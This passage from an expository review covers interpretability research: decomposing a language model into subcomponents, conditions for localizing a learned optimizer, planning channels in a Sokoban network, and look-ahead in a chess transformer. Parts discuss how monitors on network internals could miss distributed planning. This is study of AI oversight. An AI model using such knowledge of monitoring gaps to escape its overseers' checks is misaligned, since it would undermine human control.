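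The second penalty is roughly n log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that is important at n positions in the text. If one subcomponent handles two mechanisms, each needed at 100 different positions, the penalty is 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530. Using two separate subcomponents lowers the total penalty to 2 × 100 × log₂ 101, or about 1,332. The total importance is 200 either way, so penalizing it alone would not favor separating them.

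The researchers allowed 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices, and the method used 9,972. On average, only 205 were important at each position. In separate runs with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This stability is an advantage over methods whose results depend largely on how many groups the researcher chooses.

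The decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. The table shows the loss on new text (lower is better) and how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent point in the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
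| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The small changes in loss correspond to a considerable drop in quality, because models improve slowly late in training. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for damaging combinations of changes to subcomponents labelled unimportant. After 20 steps of the search, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's predictions differ from the original's, was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the output no longer resembled the original's, so some of these subcomponents clearly matter in combination. The researchers do not think complete resistance to such searches is necessary, since a search can exploit random noise in unused parts, but they expect much more resistance is possible.

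Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, argues that subcomponents can be trusted to reflect real computational structure if they have properties such as adding up to the original network, being simple, being important on few inputs, and preserving the model's behaviour. The subcomponents in these results only partly preserve the model's behaviour, so they support this conclusion less firmly than the toy networks do.

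#### Mechanisms that cross attention heads

The strongest argument for using subcomponents as the unit comes from the attention layers. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous word or word piece, and researchers usually treat that head as a separate functional part. In this model, one pair of subcomponents produced much of that behaviour across several heads in the same layer. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing other subcomponents of the same kind had little effect. A study that treated each head as a unit would have split this mechanism into several parts.

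The researchers also tried to change one behaviour by editing a single subcomponent that was active after the first character of emoticons such as ":)". The edit made the model predict an "o", as in the surprised face ":o", with limited effects on other text. They chose this example because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so we can't infer from it how separable most behaviours are. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples changed the behaviour with fewer side effects.

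#### Pieces are not yet modules

A subcomponent is usually much smaller than a module. To find modules, researchers would have to group thousands of subcomponents and show that the groups interact little. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a clustering method for this but rarely used it, because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. The method groups subcomponents that are important at the same position in a text, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts work at different positions, as can happen when attention carries information from one word to another.

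The decomposition also relies on different mechanisms being needed at different times. It can find a mechanism that is almost always active, as the attention example shows. But if two mechanisms in the same layer were needed at every position of every text, the training objective would do little to separate them.

The model in this study is also tiny by current standards. The largest model in the 46-task comparison of neurons has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters. Nobody has yet checked whether the four domains in that comparison would still look separate if the units were subcomponents instead of neurons.

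## Where a learned optimizer could sit in a network

A network can divide into parts even if none of them contains a learned optimizer, and if the network does have one, there may be no division that isolates it. People can monitor or remove a learned optimizer as a single part only if that part meets conditions that most measures of modularity do not test.

### What a localized optimizer requires

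In a network that steers a delivery van, a learned optimizer could sit entirely within one group of neurons. The group would receive the map and the destination through a limited interface, work out how long each route would take, and pick the fastest. It would then send the next turn to the rest of the network, which handles the steering.

An optimizer could lack any of these properties. If the group of neurons only calculated travel times, and neurons elsewhere weighed them against fuel costs, the network would still compare routes after the group was removed, but with worse information. If the group exchanged signals with the whole network at every step, anyone monitoring it would have to follow most of the network. If later neurons could replace the chosen turn with another, the group's choice would not reliably predict where the van went.

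Structural measures such as the n-cut give only weak evidence about the interface between a learned optimizer and the rest of the network, because connection weight is a poor guide to how much information passes between parts. Counting the bits exchanged under intervention would test the interface more directly.

Ablation and patching help test whether a part of a network passes on a choice, because they show whether the output depends on that part. They don't distinguish a part that chooses from a part that supplies facts. If a network uses a map to steer a van, removing the neurons that process the map would also send the van the wrong way.

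None of the measures directly tests whether a network compares options. Training a weight mask comes closest, if researchers can define the comparison as a separate subtask, but the training can also create an ability that the network never had. Better evidence would be that the network represents options it does not take, and that changing its rating of one of them changes what it does.

Neither grouping neurons that activate together nor counting the neurons that two tasks share tests any of the requirements for a learned optimizer. An optimizer could use one shared set of neurons for every task, or it could sit among the task-specific neurons of a single domain.

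### The case against expecting a module

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post from the winter 2022 cohort of an alignment research programme, argues that transformers and convolutional networks probably have no distinct optimizer module. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search through many lines of play and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching. According to the post, networks likely contain a similar mixture of heuristics and fragments of search, rather than a clean procedure such as Monte Carlo tree search, which chess engines like AlphaZero use to explore promising moves.

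The main reason is that a clean search repeats the same step many times, but a feedforward network uses each layer only once per input. It would need a copy of the step in each layer, so n layers would allow only about n steps. According to the post, heuristics would probably make better use of the same space, especially since superposition lets a network pack many of them together. The residual stream also lets a shallow search spread across all the layers. One attention layer could narrow the options, an MLP could evaluate those that remain, and later layers could continue with different heuristics.

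The post also cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system whose network, without tree search, reaches an Elo rating of 3,055, higher than those of the best human players. It concedes that the network could achieve this either by simulating moves or by using heuristics that approximate a search.

If this view is right, failing to find a module does not show that a network has no optimizer. A search spread over many layers and mixed with heuristics could leave the network no easier to divide into modules than its shuffled copies. Part of the search could also take place outside the network, since a language model that reasons step by step can write down intermediate results and use them later.

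#### The reply

One commenter finds the argument from superposition inconsistent, reasoning that if superposition lets a network do so much at once, the network has room for a copy of the search step in every layer, especially if a general search process reduces the loss on many tasks. The reply, given with great uncertainty, was that copies still seem a less efficient use of space. Another commenter predicts general problem-solving circuits that many parts of the network use, as parts of a program call the same subroutine, but does not expect these circuits to perform tree search.

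The comments also cite 12-layer transformers that learned from examples in their prompts and performed about as well as small networks trained on the same examples with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Twelve layers cannot carry out 5,000 such steps in sequence, so the similar performance does not show that the transformers use the same procedure. In another experiment, researchers could recover a transformer's estimate of a linear rule more accurately from later layers, which suggests that the transformer refines the estimate from layer to layer. That iterative process would run through much of the network instead of occupying one part.

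The post makes an exception for recurrent architectures, which can repeat a step without copying it. The clearest case of learned planning comes from a recurrent network.

### The Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The most studied Sokoban network has three recurrent convolutional layers, and it runs through them three times before every move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation for every square of the board. The network had no built-in model of the game and learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

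In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) hypothesized that such a network would contain candidate plans and evaluations of them. The first results supported only part of this. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would leave each square. When the researchers changed the activations to make this probe predict a different direction, the box moved in that direction 44 percent of the time. They found no plans represented side by side and no values for choosing between them.

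#### Which layers hold the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate probes for each layer of a similar network. A probe could use the 32 activations at a single square to predict how the agent would enter that square and where it would push a box from there. The probes worked about equally well in all three layers.

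To test whether the network used this information, they built levels with a short and a long route and changed the activations to favour the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Long route for the agent | Long route for a box |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Changes of the same size in random directions succeeded 4 to 34 percent of the time. The plan is therefore present in every layer, and changing it in any one layer can redirect the network.

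The architecture affects how the plan is distributed. In a nine-layer network that ran only once per move, the probes found the box plan mainly in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's own path in layers 8 and 9. Changing the box plan worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8, so the layer where a plan is easiest to detect may not be the layer that determines it.

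Bush and colleagues also tested a feedforward network with 24 blocks of layers. Its box plans became clearer up to about the tenth block and its agent paths up to about the sixteenth. This network seems to refine its plan step by step without recurrence, which the forum post described as an inefficient use of layers. The probes do not show whether successive blocks repeat the same operation or use different heuristics.

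#### Which channels hold it

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could see the plan in single channels without a probe. For example, a high activation in a "box right" channel at some square means that the network plans to push a box right from there. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 of them as path channels, which store the movements of boxes, the agent or both. Their labels give the following distribution:

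| What the channels represent | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths of boxes | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Paths of the agent | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Paths in several directions | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| The next move | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Targets, boxes or the agent | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Unclear | 11 | 8 | 2 |

The path channels are spread almost evenly across the layers, with 19 in the first and 20 in each of the others. To test their importance, the researchers erased what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps but let them respond to the current board. Erasing this memory in all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in a random 37 of the path channels reduced the share by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

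The plan is thus concentrated in one kind of channel, but that kind makes up more than 60 percent of the channels in the recurrent layers. One reason for having so many is that each convolution can move information only one square, so having these channels in several layers lets a path grow faster, by several squares before each move. Another is that some channels store moves up to about ten steps ahead and others store later ones, which allows the network to plan two different pushes from the same square.

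#### Where the choice happens

The weights between path channels extend paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles create negative activations, which travel back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete at a square, the channels for different directions inhibit one another until only the strongest stays active. Deleting the weights between the "box down" and "box right" channels left two competing plans active at once. The network therefore compares plans in the same channels that store them, with no separate part that ranks finished plans.

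The output is much narrower. Four channels in the last layer extract the agent's next move from the path channels, and four more copy it across the whole board for the final MLP. The researchers could change the agent's action about 99 percent of the time by editing either set. The input has no such bottleneck, because every recurrent layer receives the encoded image of the board directly.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a learned optimizer with goals of its own, and they present it as a model organism, a simple case for studying such optimizers. The network's goals are the least certain part of this claim. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they can identify "sort of a value function".

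The network's preference for short paths has no channel of its own. The network usually picks short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. When the researchers started it with two partial paths, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-step path over the seven-step one. Removing an "objective" from this network would mean changing how paths grow and compete throughout the three layers.

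The network therefore passes on a choice through a small interface, as required, but the planner makes up most of the network. This may be because the network only plays Sokoban. A planner in a language model could take up a much smaller share, since the model does many other things. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more networks trained from different starting weights, so the arrangement is at least typical of this architecture and game.

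### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with tree search. Researchers have studied one of its networks without the external search, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14), each with 24 attention heads. It processes the 64 squares of the board much as a language model processes words.

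In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. They counted the opponent's reply as the second move and the player's next move as the third. Using activation patching, they replaced the network's activations at one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board, and measured how much this reduced the weight the network gave to the correct first move.

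In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land was unusually important. Changing it at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the right move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. The most influential of the remaining squares, apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, had less than a third of this effect on the log odds. In the last layers, the first move's destination became the most important square.

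Head 12 in layer 12 carries some of this information from one square to the other. The researchers set to zero the single number that controls how strongly this head passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this had an effect at least as large as lowering the right move's probability from 50 to 18 percent. Deleting all of the head's other 4,095 connections between squares at once usually had a smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, so this link is extremely concentrated.

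The analysis of future moves is much more widely distributed. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. When they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information about the consequences of the third move, the network's support for the right first move fell sharply in 60 percent of the puzzles tested. A monitor on head 12 in layer 12 would therefore capture some of the results of look-ahead but little of the process that produced them.

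#### Different heads for different positions

The prominent head also reflects the choice of puzzles. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent before filtering. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves shared a destination and replaced the output of one head at a time:

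| Destinations of the first three moves | Most important heads |
|---|---|
| First two the same, third different | Layer 12, head 12 |
| All three the same | Layer 11, heads 10 and 13 |
| Last two the same, first different | No strong head |
| All different | No strong head |

The network could look ahead even without a strong head, since several heads could share the work or compensate for one another. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though the probe for that move was not very accurate.

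Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compared several. Cruz studied 609 puzzles with alternative lines and found that disturbing the squares needed for one line often made the network choose the other. This is evidence that the network evaluates more than one line, but it does not show where the comparison happens.

#### Later layers can overrule the result

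Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested whether look-ahead determines the network's move. They calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the right move but the full network did not. Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. The third move's destination was again important in the middle and late layers, and the same connection in head 12 of layer 12 still mattered.

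In 63 percent of these puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the final MLP block must have replaced it, usually with a quieter move. When the researchers changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network placed less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 72 percent of the puzzles.

They conclude that learned preferences for safe play override the result of the look-ahead. But the intervention isn't specific to that conflict, because on a more general set of puzzles it also solved 34 percent of those that no layer had solved before. The last layer also improves the network's play overall, raising its rating from 1,670 to 2,268 in their tournament.

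Look-ahead is therefore only one influence on this network's final move, and other considerations in later layers can outweigh it. This resembles the mix of search and heuristics predicted in the forum post. Someone who monitored only the look-ahead would sometimes predict the wrong move.

### A planner in several copies

These results suggest that a network might contain several partial copies of a planner, though none of the studies tested this directly. Csordás and colleagues found that networks learned the same addition separately for each pair of inputs. If planning follows the same pattern, a network could learn to compare options separately for each kind of problem, with some shared components.

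The Sokoban player already has some duplication of this kind. Its channels for the agent's path and its channels for the boxes use separate weights to extend a path, although the operation is nearly the same. In the chess network, the important heads change with the pattern of moves. But these heads could be supplying different inputs to one shared process, because Cruz's test identifies which heads carry important information, not which part of the network compares the options.

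A direct test would be to find all the parts the network needs to look ahead in one kind of position, remove them together, and check whether it can still look ahead in other kinds. If it could, removing the planner found on one set of problems would leave other planners in place.
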